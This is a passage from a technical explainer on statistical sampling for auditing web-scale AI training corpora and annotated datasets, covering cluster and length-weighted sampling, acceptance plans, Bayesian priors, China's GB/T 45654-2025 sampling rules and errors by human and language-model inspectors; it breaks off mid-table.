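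Kreutzer and colleagues warn that neither column describes a whole dataset, because they deliberately chose the smallest languages and those for which they had speakers. The figures for single languages are more reliable, though a sample of 100 lines leaves a margin of error of up to 10 points either way. That is precise enough to tell a very bad collection from a good one, but some of the 87 that scored below 50 percent may be just above it. A later audit found a similar result for one of the worst cases, the English–Lombard pairs in WikiMatrix, of which Kreutzer and colleagues had found 12 percent usable. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) report in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* that this audit, by Ramponi, also covered CCAligned and OSCAR and put the correct share of the Lombard data at 12.8 percent.

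### Sampling whole files or websites

Drawing documents scattered across a corpus can require a lot of downloading. Oepen and colleagues distribute HPLT 3.0 as about 50 terabytes in some 3,000 files. If the files were of equal size, a thousand random documents would lie in about 850 of them. Sampling a few whole files or websites, which statisticians call *clusters*, greatly reduces the download.

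Reading from the beginning of the data until the sample is large enough is easier still. Zhang and colleagues did this in their audit of Chinese corpora. In their test on Common Crawl data, it was 22 times faster than a true random draw and about as accurate. That result may not hold for other corpora. Oepen and colleagues sorted the HPLT 3.0 files by a quality score, so the first pages of a file may be much better or worse than the last. Zhang and colleagues also audited HPLT 3.0, and if they read it from the start too, their figure for it may describe one end of the quality range.

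Even randomly chosen clusters have a cost, because pages from the same website tend to be good or bad together. Let r be the correlation between the scores of two pages from the same site. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any two pages in the corpus, and 1 if every site is either wholly sound or wholly defective. When an inspector reads m pages from a site, the variance of their total score has m terms for the single pages, each p(1 − p). It also has m(m − 1) terms for pairs of pages, each r × p(1 − p). For m unrelated pages only the first part would remain. Dividing the whole by that part gives the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

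design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose a checker reads 4,000 pages, 20 from each of 200 domains, and r is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the sample is about as precise as 4,000 / 6.7, or about 600, independent pages. The table shows other ways to divide the 4,000 pages among domains, with margins of error for a defect rate of 5 percent.

| Domains | Pages from each | Design effect | Worth this many independent pages | Margin (points) |
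|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 4,000 | ± 0.7 |
| 800 | 5 | 2.2 | 1,818 | ± 1.0 |
| 200 | 20 | 6.7 | 597 | ± 1.7 |
| 40 | 100 | 30.7 | 130 | ± 3.7 |

Reading more pages from the same 200 domains hardly helps, so it is better to add domains. However many pages the inspectors read from those 200, their estimate will be no more precise than one from 200 / 0.3, or about 667, independent pages.

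Clustered defects don't widen the margin of error of a simple random sample of documents. Each draw is equally likely to pick any document in the corpus, so drawing one page from a bad site doesn't make drawing another from that site more likely. The Slovak part of FineWeb2 is a good test because its largest defect is extremely clustered. Šuppa and colleagues found a machine-generated content farm of 1,408,437 pages, 5.32 percent of the documents, all on 2,851 of the corpus's 351,844 hosts (web addresses such as news.example.com). A simple random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 farm pages, and the ordinary formula would give the right margin, about 2.5 percentage points either way, even though they all come from one operator.

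Cluster sampling would do much worse on the same corpus. If a checker picked 20 hosts, giving each a chance proportional to its number of pages, and read 15 pages from each, the sample would miss the farm about a third of the time. Giving every host the same chance would be worse. The farm's hosts are unusually large but make up only 0.8 percent of all hosts, so an unweighted estimate would average about 0.8 percent instead of 5.3 percent.

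Cluster sampling still makes sense when one judgment covers a whole site, as it often does for copyright permission. For most other defects, reading the documents takes much more effort than fetching them from scattered positions in a frozen, numbered corpus, so clustering saves little.

### Sampling in proportion to length

In *monetary-unit sampling*, auditors number every dollar in an account, pick dollars at random and check the entry that each one belongs to. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, calls this method probability-proportional-to-size sampling. In an example the guide uses for a different purpose, a company buys $2 million of equipment and buildings in 405 purchases, five of which total $1.6 million. A random purchase has about a 1 percent chance of being one of those five, while a random dollar has an 80 percent chance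 of coming from them.

For a corpus, tokens take the place of dollars. A program goes down the list of documents, keeping a running total of their lengths. It then draws random numbers between 1 and the grand total, and for each number it selects the document in which the running total reaches it. A document of 10,000 tokens is ten times as likely to be selected as one of 1,000. The share of selections that are defective therefore directly estimates the share of tokens in defective documents, without the length correction needed for a sample that gave every document an equal chance. The Slovak content farm's pages average 1,011 words, against 438 for the corpus, so it holds 12.3 percent of the words, and 300 length-proportional draws would include about 37 of its pages instead of 16.

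Sampling documents in proportion to their length suits a developer who has chosen to count tokens, but it is a poor way to find problems in short documents. If the extraction program loses all of a page's text, the page has a length of zero and can never be selected. The PCAOB requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, so a checker should count such pages separately.

Weighting each document by one over its length turns a length-proportional sample back into an estimate of the document rate, but this loses precision. Suppose half the documents have 200 tokens and half have 2,000. Of 1,100 draws, about 1,000 will land on long documents and 100 on short ones, and each short one must then count ten times as much. The usual approximation for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 2,000²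 / 11,000, or about 364 documents. A checker who needs both the document rate and the token rate may do better to draw two samples.

### Common categories and rare phrases

Zhang and colleagues checked a sample against a full count, which few auditors of web data can afford to do. Their program begins with single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, so a phrase that spam pages repeat endlessly ends up as one token. A language model then sorts the tokens into six categories, with the help of web search results. One category is normal content. The others are adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and anomalous phrases, and their combined share is what the study calls pollution. (How far to trust a model as an inspector is a separate question.)

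A sample of 0.25 percent of the text reproduced the category shares with a relative error of 4.25 percent. For a category with a true share of 20 percent, that is an error of less than one percentage point. Sampling took 148 times less computing time than the full count but found only 76.83 percent of the distinct tokens.

Both results follow from how sampling works. A category's share is a sum over thousands of tokens, and the most frequent ones dominate it. Their frequencies in the sample had a 99.93 percent correlation with the full count. When Zhang and colleagues compared only the rank order of the tokens, so that a rare token mattered as much as a common one, the correlation fell to 86.88 percent. A phrase that occurs 400 times in the corpus occurs on average once in a 0.25 percent sample. If its occurrences are scattered, it has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the sample, and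 a phrase that appears there only once or twice is unlikely to become a token. A checker can therefore use a small sample to estimate how much gambling spam a corpus contains, but not to compile a complete list of gambling phrases for a filter.

Zhang and colleagues used the same method to track the Chinese pages in Common Crawl over time. From each year's February crawl, they sampled 1 percent of the Chinese text, about 10 gigabytes. The table gives rounded percentages of the tokens they counted.

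| February crawl | All pollution | Adult content | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 2022 | 62% | 55% | 1.1% |
| 2023 | 63% | 56% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 35% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 38% | 31% | 0.7% |
| 2026 | 80% | 69% | 0.2% |

The 80 percent for 2026 is a share of counted tokens, not of Chinese pages. The study counts only tokens of at least three Chinese characters, which overrepresents spam because most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, while spam pages are full of long stock phrases. If an ordinary page contained 10 of the counted tokens and a spam page 100, a crawl in which 28 percent of the pages were spam would have a pollution figure of about 80 percent. The real ratio between the two kinds of page is unknown, so the table cannot give the share of bad documents. Estimating that share would require drawing a sample of documents and judging them.

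The changes from year to year are more informative, since the method stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues estimate the relative error of a 1 percent sample at under 3 percent, far too little to explain a rise from 38 to almost 80 percent. They conclude that Chinese web content is shifting. That may be right, but a change in which sites Common Crawl's program visits could produce the same jump. Telling the two explanations apart would take a second source, such as another organisation's crawl from the same months, rather than a larger sample of the same six crawls.

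## How many documents to check, and what a pass proves

Even with a fair draw, the checker must choose how many documents the inspectors will read and how many defects to allow. Both numbers follow from the tolerable defect rate and the two risks the data's user has accepted. The calculation assumes a simple random sample from a much larger corpus and inspectors who never misjudge a document. Real inspectors make mistakes, and reading more documents doesn't correct them.

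### When the inspectors find no defects

With a defect rate of p, n random documents are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The checker wants this probability to be no more than 5 percent when p equals the tolerable rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a tolerable defect rate of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the required sample size is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, which the checker rounds up to 299. If all 299 documents are sound, the 95 percent upper bound on the defect rate is 1 percent.

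| Upper bound on the defect rate | Clean documents needed | Bad documents this allows in a corpus of ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 million |
| 1% | 299 | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 million |

The same formula works for anything that either happens or doesn't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests in which testers send an AI model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 percent takes 299 harmless answers.

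The logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p and the upper bound is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, who tend to be reassured when they have never seen a complication. A surgeon who has done an operation 60 times without a death can rule out a death rate above about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not one of 3 or 4 percent. The exact bound is 4.87 percent, so the rule is slightly conservative.

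Each further decimal place costs ten times as much reading, which makes very rare defects a problem of their own.

### When they find some

With defects in the sample, the checker looks for the highest defect rate at which so few would still be reasonably likely. If the inspectors found k defects in n documents, the exact upper bound is the rate p that solves

P(at most k defects) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

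where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i documents out of n. When k is 0 only one term remains, (1 − p)ⁿ, and the formula is the one above. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934. A spreadsheet solves the equation with BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

| Defects in 1,000 documents | Rate in the sample | Upper bound for the corpus |
|---|---|---|
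| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.69% |
| 50 | 5% | 6.3% |

A checker who wants to prove that a corpus is bad needs a lower bound on the defect rate instead. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on deciding whether a change to an AI agent improved it, gives the formula, which in a spreadsheet is BETA.INV(0.05, k, n−k+1). For k = 50 defects in n = 1,000 documents, the bound is 3.9 percent, which would be strong evidence against a supplier who had promised at most 3 percent.

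### The price of allowing no defects

The sampling plan (299, 0) checks 299 documents and accepts the corpus only if all are sound. It is the smallest plan that keeps the risk of wrong acceptance at 5 percent for a tolerable defect rate of 1 percent, but it often rejects corpora that are good enough. A corpus with a defect rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, passes only about 22 percent of the time, according to the calculation in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). To pass 95 percent of the time, a corpus needs a defect rate below 0.017 percent, about one-sixtieth of the limit.

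*Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) examines the sampling plans that European rules allow for measuring instruments. One plan from an international standard, written (50, 0), tests 50 instruments and accepts the batch only if none are faulty. It rejects 39.5 percent of batches in which 1 percent of the instruments are faulty, although the rules treat such batches as good. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to reduce the fault rate to about 0.1 percent.

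The remedy is to read more documents and allow a few defects. Each of the four plans below has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a corpus whose true defect rate is 1 percent. They differ in how often they accept corpora with lower defect rates.

| Plan (n, c) | Passes at a true rate of 0.1% | at 0.5% | at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (299, 0) | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| (473, 1) | 92% | 32% | 5% |
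| (1,049, 5) | 99.9% | 57% | 5% |
| (3,140, 22) | nearly 100% | 95% | 5% |

A developer who expects a defect rate of about 0.5 percent should therefore budget for roughly 3,100 documents. Reading 299 would save money only if none of them were defective.

### Two inequalities fix a plan

Each row of the table is part of an *operating characteristic curve*, which gives a plan's probability of accepting a corpus at every defect rate. A sampling plan's curve slopes down as the defect rate rises, and a larger sample makes it steeper. Only a full inspection can achieve the ideal curve, which stays at 100 percent up to the tolerable rate and then drops immediately to zero.

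To choose a plan, the user of the data names two points on the curve. One is a good rate, g, at which the corpus should almost always pass. The other is the tolerable rate, t, at which it should almost always fail. With α as the risk of wrong rejection and β as the risk of wrong acceptance, the plan must satisfy

P(at most c defects, if the true rate is g) ≥ 1 − α

P(at most c defects, if the true rate is t) ≤ β

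A short search finds n and c, since no formula gives them directly. Starting at c = 0, it finds the smallest n that satisfies the lower inequality, which protects the user of the data. It then tests whether the upper inequality, which protects the supplier, still holds at that n. If not, the search raises c by one and tries again. With g at 0.5 percent, t at 1 percent and both risks at 5 percent, the search stops at c = 22. The closer g and t are, the longer the search runs and the larger the sample becomes.

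Many factories skip this step and take a plan from a printed table, usually one in ISO 2859-1. These tables have hardly changed since an American military standard of 1950, according to *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024). A buyer looks up the plan by batch size and "acceptance quality limit", which the standards define as the worst tolerable quality level. For 1,200 items and a limit of 1 percent, the table gives the plan (80, 2). This plan passes 95 percent of batches in which 1 percent of items are defective, but also 57 percent of batches with 3 percent defective and 23 percent of those with 5 percent.

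That is less risky than it looks, because ISO 2859-1 is for a continuing series of batches from one process, and a poor supplier will probably fail on a later batch. A developer who trains on a corpus once has no later batch to check. ISO 2859-2, which is for isolated batches, fits this case better, and it is better still for developers to run the search themselves.

### Stopping early

Inspectors can often decide well before they have read the whole sample. If 30 of the first 100 documents in a sample of 1,000 are defective, they don't need to read the other 900. Double and sequential sampling plans let them stop early in such cases without raising the risk of accepting bad data or rejecting good data.

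In a double plan, the inspectors read one sample and take a second only if the result is unclear. In an example from Klie and colleagues, the inspectors read 298 items from a batch of 1,000 labelled items, accept the batch if at most 4 are wrong and reject it if more than 11 are. Otherwise they read another 298 and accept the batch if the two samples together contain at most 11 errors. A fixed plan with the same guarantees requires reading 428 items every time.

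A sequential plan can stop after any document. Its usual form, from the statistician Abraham Wald, tracks the ratio of how likely the results so far would be at the tolerable rate to how likely they would be at the good rate. The ratio starts at 1. If t is 3 percent, g is 1 percent, α is 1 percent and β is 10 percent, each defect multiplies the ratio by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each sound document multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The inspectors reject the corpus when the ratio climbs to (1 − β)/α, or 90, and accept it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), or about 0.1. So they accept after 113 documents if none is defective, and each defect adds about 55 documents to that number. They reject if they find five defects among the first 53 documents. A fixed plan for the same risks would be (590, 12).

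If a corpus has a true defect rate of around 2 percent, the ratio can stay between the two limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore stop when the sample reaches the fixed plan's size and apply that plan's limit on defects, a method they call curtailment.

These plans work only if the checker fixes the stopping rule in advance. Suppose a checker starts with (299, 0), finds one defect, reads on to 473 hoping to find no more, and after another defect reads on to 628. Each plan alone has a 5 percent risk of passing a corpus with 1 percent defects. Used one after another, they have a combined risk of 9.3 percent, which grows with every further extension. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software that looks for AI-written text, where an error guarantee for one fixed test does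 not cover the most suspicious result out of several.

### Acceptance sampling for labelled data

Klie and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply acceptance sampling to data annotation, in which people label text or images. In two settings, they compared it with reading enough items to estimate the error rate within a chosen margin.

| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Good rate | 1% | 2% |
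| Tolerable rate | 3% | 5% |
| Risk of wrong rejection | 1% | 5% |
| Risk of wrong acceptance | 10% | 20% |
| Margin for the estimate | ± 1 point | ± 2 points |

Klie and colleagues then tested the plans on two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL 2003 has 3,380 sentences in which annotators marked names of people, places and organisations, and 6.42 percent of the sentences contain a mistake. IMDB has 24,799 film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and 2.01 percent of the labels are wrong. They simulated 1,000 inspections for each dataset and setting, and the table gives the average number of items inspected. The estimate has two sizes because the number needed depends on the expected error rate, and the table gives one size for the good rate and one for the tolerable rate.

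| Dataset and setting | Fixed plan | Double plan, stopping early | Sequential plan with a cap | Estimate with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 361 | 92 | 803 or 1,389 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 185 | 98 | 288 or 443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 683 | 462 | 992 or 1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 348 | 155 | 260 or 501 |

The plans correctly rejected CoNLL 2003 almost every time, since its error rate is above both limits. Under the strict setting, the verdicts on IMDB were mixed, which is also correct because its 2 percent error rate lies between the good rate and the tolerable rate, where the user has asked for no guarantee. Under the relaxed setting, most plans usually accepted IMDB.

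The saving of up to half comes mainly from the capped sequential plan, which reaches or nearly reaches it in most rows. Most of that gain comes from stopping early, and it is largest when the data are clearly bad. The fixed plan does much less well. On IMDB under the relaxed setting, it needed 305 items, more than the 260 needed for an estimate that assumes the good rate. Without the cap, the sequential plan read an average of 620 items in the same setting, about twice as many as the fixed plan.

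The sizes in the table also fit a risk of wrong acceptance half as large as the stated one, 5 percent and 10 percent, so the plans are somewhat bigger than the settings require. The results come from simulations on finished datasets, and Klie and colleagues note that the plans still need testing in a working annotation project. Anyone who needs the error rate, for instance to compare two sources, should still make the estimate, because a sequential plan that stops after 92 items gives only a rough one.

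Later work has extended the idea to AI annotators. *JABER* (2026) describes a sequential scheme that decides after each judgment whether to request another from a team of people and models. In one of its tests, asking more models from the same family worked less well than accepting the first answer, because related models tend to make the same errors.

### What a pass does not prove

A plan with a 5 percent risk of wrong acceptance passes a corpus at the tolerable rate 5 percent of the time. This does not mean that a corpus that passed has a 95 percent chance of being good. Klie and colleagues make this kind of mistake when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the good rate "with a chance of β". If that were literally true, only 10 percent of the batches accepted under their strict setting would be good. They may have meant 1 − β, but that would also be wrong.

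The chance that a passed corpus is good depends on the share of good corpora among those checked. If a checker applies the plan (299, 0) to a mix of corpora, some with a defect rate of 0.1 percent and the others with 1 percent, the good ones pass 74 percent of the time and the bad ones 5 percent.

| Good corpora among the 1,000 | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Share of passes that are bad |
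|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 371 | 25 | 6% |
| 100 | 74 | 45 | 38% |
| 10 | 7 | 49 | 87% |

The plan and its risks are the same in every row. If a supplier sells only bad corpora, every one that passes is bad.

Kaur puts the relation in terms of odds. The odds that the corpus is bad, after a clean sample, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(clean sample, if bad) / P(clean sample, if good)

For the 1,000 corpora this factor is 0.0495/0.741, or about 1/15. A clean sample therefore divides the odds of a bad corpus by about fifteen, which is strong evidence. But if those odds were nine to one beforehand, they are still 0.6 to one afterwards, which is the 38 percent in the table. The factor also depends on how far apart the two rates are. In Kaur's example of 520 harmless answers, the factor for a harm rate of 0.1 percent against one of 0.05 percent is 0.77, which should hardly change anyone's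 mind.

### What a Bayesian analysis adds

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the corpus is good given the sample, which is what people want to know. It requires the checker to state a prior, meaning how likely each defect rate was before anyone looked at the sample. Göb and colleagues argue that buyers need both this kind of risk and the traditional kind, the chance of a pass at a given defect rate. The traditional kind is useful for designing a plan, because a buyer knows which defect rates would be harmful. Once the result is in, the true rate is still unknown, so only the probability of a given defect rate after that result is informative.

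The prior is a beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After an inspector finds k defective items in a sample of n, the parameters become a + k and b + n − k. The prior therefore works like an earlier sample of a + b items, of which a were defective, and it has less influence as the real sample grows. Göb and colleagues would take a and b from the past record of the same process, or from experts if there is no such record.

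The choice of prior can matter a great deal. In one of their cases, inspectors read 315 items from a batch of 1,200 and find no defects. If every defect rate was equally likely beforehand, their formula gives a 26 percent chance that the whole batch is free of defects. If past experience points to a rate of about 0.3 percent, the chance is 75 percent. For a corpus of ten billion documents, with every defect rate again equally likely beforehand and a sample of 4,000 documents that are all clean, the same formula gives a chance of about one in 2.5 million that the whole corpus is free of defects.

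In *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017) give a Bayesian method for deciding when a company can advertise a 95 percent probability that fewer than 5 percent of its records are wrong. They point out that neither a confidence interval nor acceptance sampling can support this claim. For a database of 300 records, the company can make the claim after checking 50 records with no errors, 77 with one error, or 101 with two. Allowing the company to stop at several points increases the risk of a false claim, but they calculate that the chance of making the claim when the true error rate is above 5 percent stays under 10 percent.

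Their prior makes every number of wrong records from 0 to 300 equally likely. They defend it as neutral, arguing that a systematic data-entry mistake could produce any number of them. With this prior, 298 clean documents from a very large corpus give a 95 percent probability that the defect rate is below 1 percent. The ordinary calculation requires almost the same sample size. The agreement is a little misleading, because under this prior the defect rate is as likely to be above 50 percent as below it before any documents are checked.

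Other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. The commonly used Jeffreys prior puts the upper bound after 299 clean documents at 0.64 percent instead of 0.99 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper posted in 2022, warns of such conflicts and recommends using whatever real information exists. Some exists for web corpora, but the spam shares that Zhang and colleagues estimated for eleven Chinese corpora differ so much that a prior based on them for a twelfth would be very wide.

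According to *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025), no standard yet offers Bayesian plans of this kind. A checker who wants to avoid arguing over the prior can report the upper bound and let readers choose their own prior.

### China's sampling rules

China has put numbers of this kind into a national standard for AI training data. GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. The standard counts 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" content as defects, including incitement to subvert state power, pornography, gender discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy.

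| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, such as a website, before and after collection | None given | At most 5% of the content is bad |
| Each type of data (text, images, audio, video), read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Each type of data, scanned with keyword lists or classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
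| All training data, for personal information | 4,000 items | No item without consent or another legal ground |
| Data the developer collected, for material whose owners forbade collection | 100 items | No such item |
| Each batch of labelled data | None given | No illegal content |

The 5 percent limit on sources and the rule on labelled batches are requirements in the body of the standard. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods for assessors.

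Human readers check 4,000 documents, and 96 percent must pass. This allows up to 160 failures, so the check is the sampling plan (4,000, 160). The table gives the plan's curve for a corpus of ten billion text documents, counting each document as one item.

| True defect rate | Bad documents in ten billion | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 million | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 350 million | 96% |
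| 4% | 400 million | 52% |
| 4.5% | 450 million | 7% |
| 5% | 500 million | 0.2% |

How strict this plan is depends on the tolerable rate. At 5 percent, the rate used for single sources, the plan is excellent, with a 0.2 percent risk of wrong acceptance. At 4 percent, which is how most people would read a pass mark of 96 percent clean, the risk is 52 percent. A corpus exactly at that limit averages 160 defects per sample, and samples fall above or below the average about equally often. Because samples vary, a developer who wants to be 95 percent sure of passing should aim for a true rate of about 3.5 percent.

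A corpus that passes with exactly 160 defects has an upper bound of 4.55 percent, or 455 million documents. For a pass to support the statement "at most 4 percent, with 95 percent confidence", the assessor would have to allow at most 139 defects. The assessor would not have to read more documents, but would fail many more developers whose data is within the limit.

The standard supports the filing procedure that Chinese regulators run for generative AI services. In a notice carried by Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security warned companies that filing is a condition of entry, not proof of safety, and that a company building a public service on a filed model still has to do its own assessment.

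Precision depends on the number of documents read, so a scan of a fixed percentage reads too few from a small corpus and far more than is useful from a large one. For a corpus of ten billion documents, a 10 percent scan reads a billion rather than 4,000. The table gives the 95 percent margins of error, in percentage points, at a defect rate of 2 percent.

| Documents in the corpus | 10 percent of them | Margin from 10 percent | Margin from 4,000 |
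|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,000 | ± 0.58 | ± 0.39 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | ± 0.08 | ± 0.43 |
| 10 billion | 1 billion | ± 0.0008 | ± 0.43 |

For the largest corpus, reading 250,000 times as many documents improves the margin by less than half a percentage point. Errors in the scanning software can easily cancel that gain. A classifier that misses a fifth of the bad documents but makes no other mistakes will report a true rate of 2.5 percent as 2 percent, whether it scans a thousand documents or a billion.

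The standard also requires developers to filter all their training data beforehand, and lists keywords and classifiers among the possible tools. A developer who uses the same classifier for the filter and the check will find almost nothing, because the classifier has already removed the documents it can recognise. Scanning does help developers find and delete bad documents, but for that purpose there is little reason to stop at 10 percent.

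The rule on personal information is far stricter than the one on illegal content because it allows no defects in the sample. If one document in a thousand contains personal information that the developer has no right to use, a sample of 4,000 will be clean less than 2 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a corpus of ten billion documents could contain only about 128,000 such documents, or one in 78,000. Few collections of ordinary web pages are likely to be that clean, so in practice whether a corpus passes will depend on how generously assessors interpret the other legal grounds. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete fiercely.

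Where the standard sets no minimum sample size, developers can make its tests easier to pass by checking fewer items. The standard requires developers to discard a batch of labelled data if a manual sample turns up any illegal content. If 1 percent of a batch is illegal, a sample of 300 items has a 95 percent chance of including some of it, but a sample of 10 has only a 10 percent chance. The check on sources has the same weakness. If 10 percent of a website's pages are bad, the site has a 39 percent chance of meeting the 5 percent limit when the developer reads 20 pages, and almost none when the developer reads 1,000.

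## Mistakes made by the people and models who do the checking

A sampling plan limits the risk of error from an unlucky draw, but it does not protect against inspectors who pass defective documents or flag sound ones. Statisticians call such mistakes *non-sampling error* because they would remain even if the inspectors read the whole corpus.

According to the PCAOB, auditors who check every entry in an account can still miss a misstatement, either because they chose a test that could not find it or because they did not recognise it in a document they examined. It says good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That may be true of invoices, which an auditor can compare with the books, but an inspector deciding whether a web page is accurate, hateful or machine-written often has nothing to compare it with.

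### What an imperfect inspector reports

Two numbers describe an inspector's reliability. *Sensitivity* is the share of defective documents that the inspector flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound documents that the inspector passes. If p is the true defect rate, then

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the defects the inspector catches, and the second counts the false alarms. Suppose a classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity scans a corpus of a million documents, 0.1 percent of which are defective.

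| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

The classifier is right about 99 percent of the time, but only about 0.1 percent of the documents are defective, so its mistakes are ten times as common as the defects. It flags 1.09 percent of the documents, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8 percent of those it flags are defective. The same doubt applies to the cleanest Chinese corpora that Zhang and colleagues audited. Their classifier was 97.32 percent accurate on its test data, and five of the eleven corpora came out below 1 percent spam.

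In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate, for doctors who want to know how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Solving the formula above for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.1 percent, which is correct. But the checker has to know the specificity very precisely. A checker who believed it was 99.1 percent would calculate a defect rate of 0.21 percent, and one who believed it was 98.9 percent would get a negative rate. To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 150,000 sound documents. Anyone who read that many could estimate the defect rate directly, to within 0.02 percentage points, and would not need the classifier.

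In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of comments on the same scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. The researchers used these figures to correct the share of pairs the model flagged as similar. When the model flags fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs, the correction gives a negative rate, which they set to zero. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 9 percent. If the model flagged 5 percent of pairs, the corrected rate would be about 2 percent, but it could be as low as zero or as high as 5 percent. To allow for this, the researchers repeated their calculation 10,000 times with slightly different values of sensitivity and specificity,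 which widened their intervals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also estimates sensitivity and specificity from a set of known answers, and reports the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

### Clean samples read by careless inspectors

After 299 clean documents, the upper bound on the defect rate is 1 percent if the inspector misses nothing. Now suppose the inspector misses half of all defects, at random. A random document is both defective and flagged with probability p/2, so the clean sample shows only that p/2 is at most 1 percent. The defect rate itself may be as high as 2 percent. In general, the checker should divide the bound by the sensitivity:

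upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × sensitivity)

Reading 598 documents instead of 299 would bring the bound back to 1 percent. This works only if the inspector misses defects at random. If the inspector never recognises a certain kind of defect, such as a well-written page with an invented statistic, the sensitivity for that kind is zero and no sample size can bound how common it is.

False alarms make a corpus look worse than it is. If an inspector wrongly flags 1 percent of sound documents, a corpus without a single defect fails the plan (299, 0) about 95 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to have a second, more careful inspector recheck every flagged document. This takes little work because few documents are flagged, but it doesn't catch the defects that the first inspector missed.

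Checkers' mistakes can outweigh the sampling error that a sampling plan controls. China's check of 4,000 items allows up to 160 failures, so a corpus with a 5 percent defect rate passes only 0.2 percent of the time. If the readers miss one defect in five, they see a rate of 4 percent, and the same corpus passes 52 percent of the time.

### Language models as inspectors

Reading thousands of pages is slow and expensive, so checkers increasingly use language models to do it. Šuppa and colleagues measured a cost of $3.42 per thousand documents for a model that was given the first 400 characters of each, so a sample of 4,000 would cost about $14.

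A checking model's mistakes on a web corpus are hard to estimate from its results on a test set. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with human labels on about 7,800 machine-written texts, from a collection made to test hate-speech detectors. The model caught 91.8 percent of the texts that people had labelled as hate, and 81.7 percent of the texts it flagged had that label. These figures imply that people labelled nearly half of the texts as hate and that the model correctly passed about 82 percent of the others. At the same rates, in a corpus where 1 percent of pages are hateful, the model would flag about 19 percent of pages, and only one in twenty of those would be hateful. Ordinary web pages such as recipes and shop listings are probably easier to pass than the test texts, so the share of flagged pages that are hateful may be much higher. A checker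 can measure that share only by testing the model on random pages from the corpus.

How well a model judges also depends on what it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, rates an inspector by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect inspector and 0 for one who flags sound and defective items equally often. Fiedler had two large models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, mark two smaller models' answers to exam questions, and compared the marks with the official answers.

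| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
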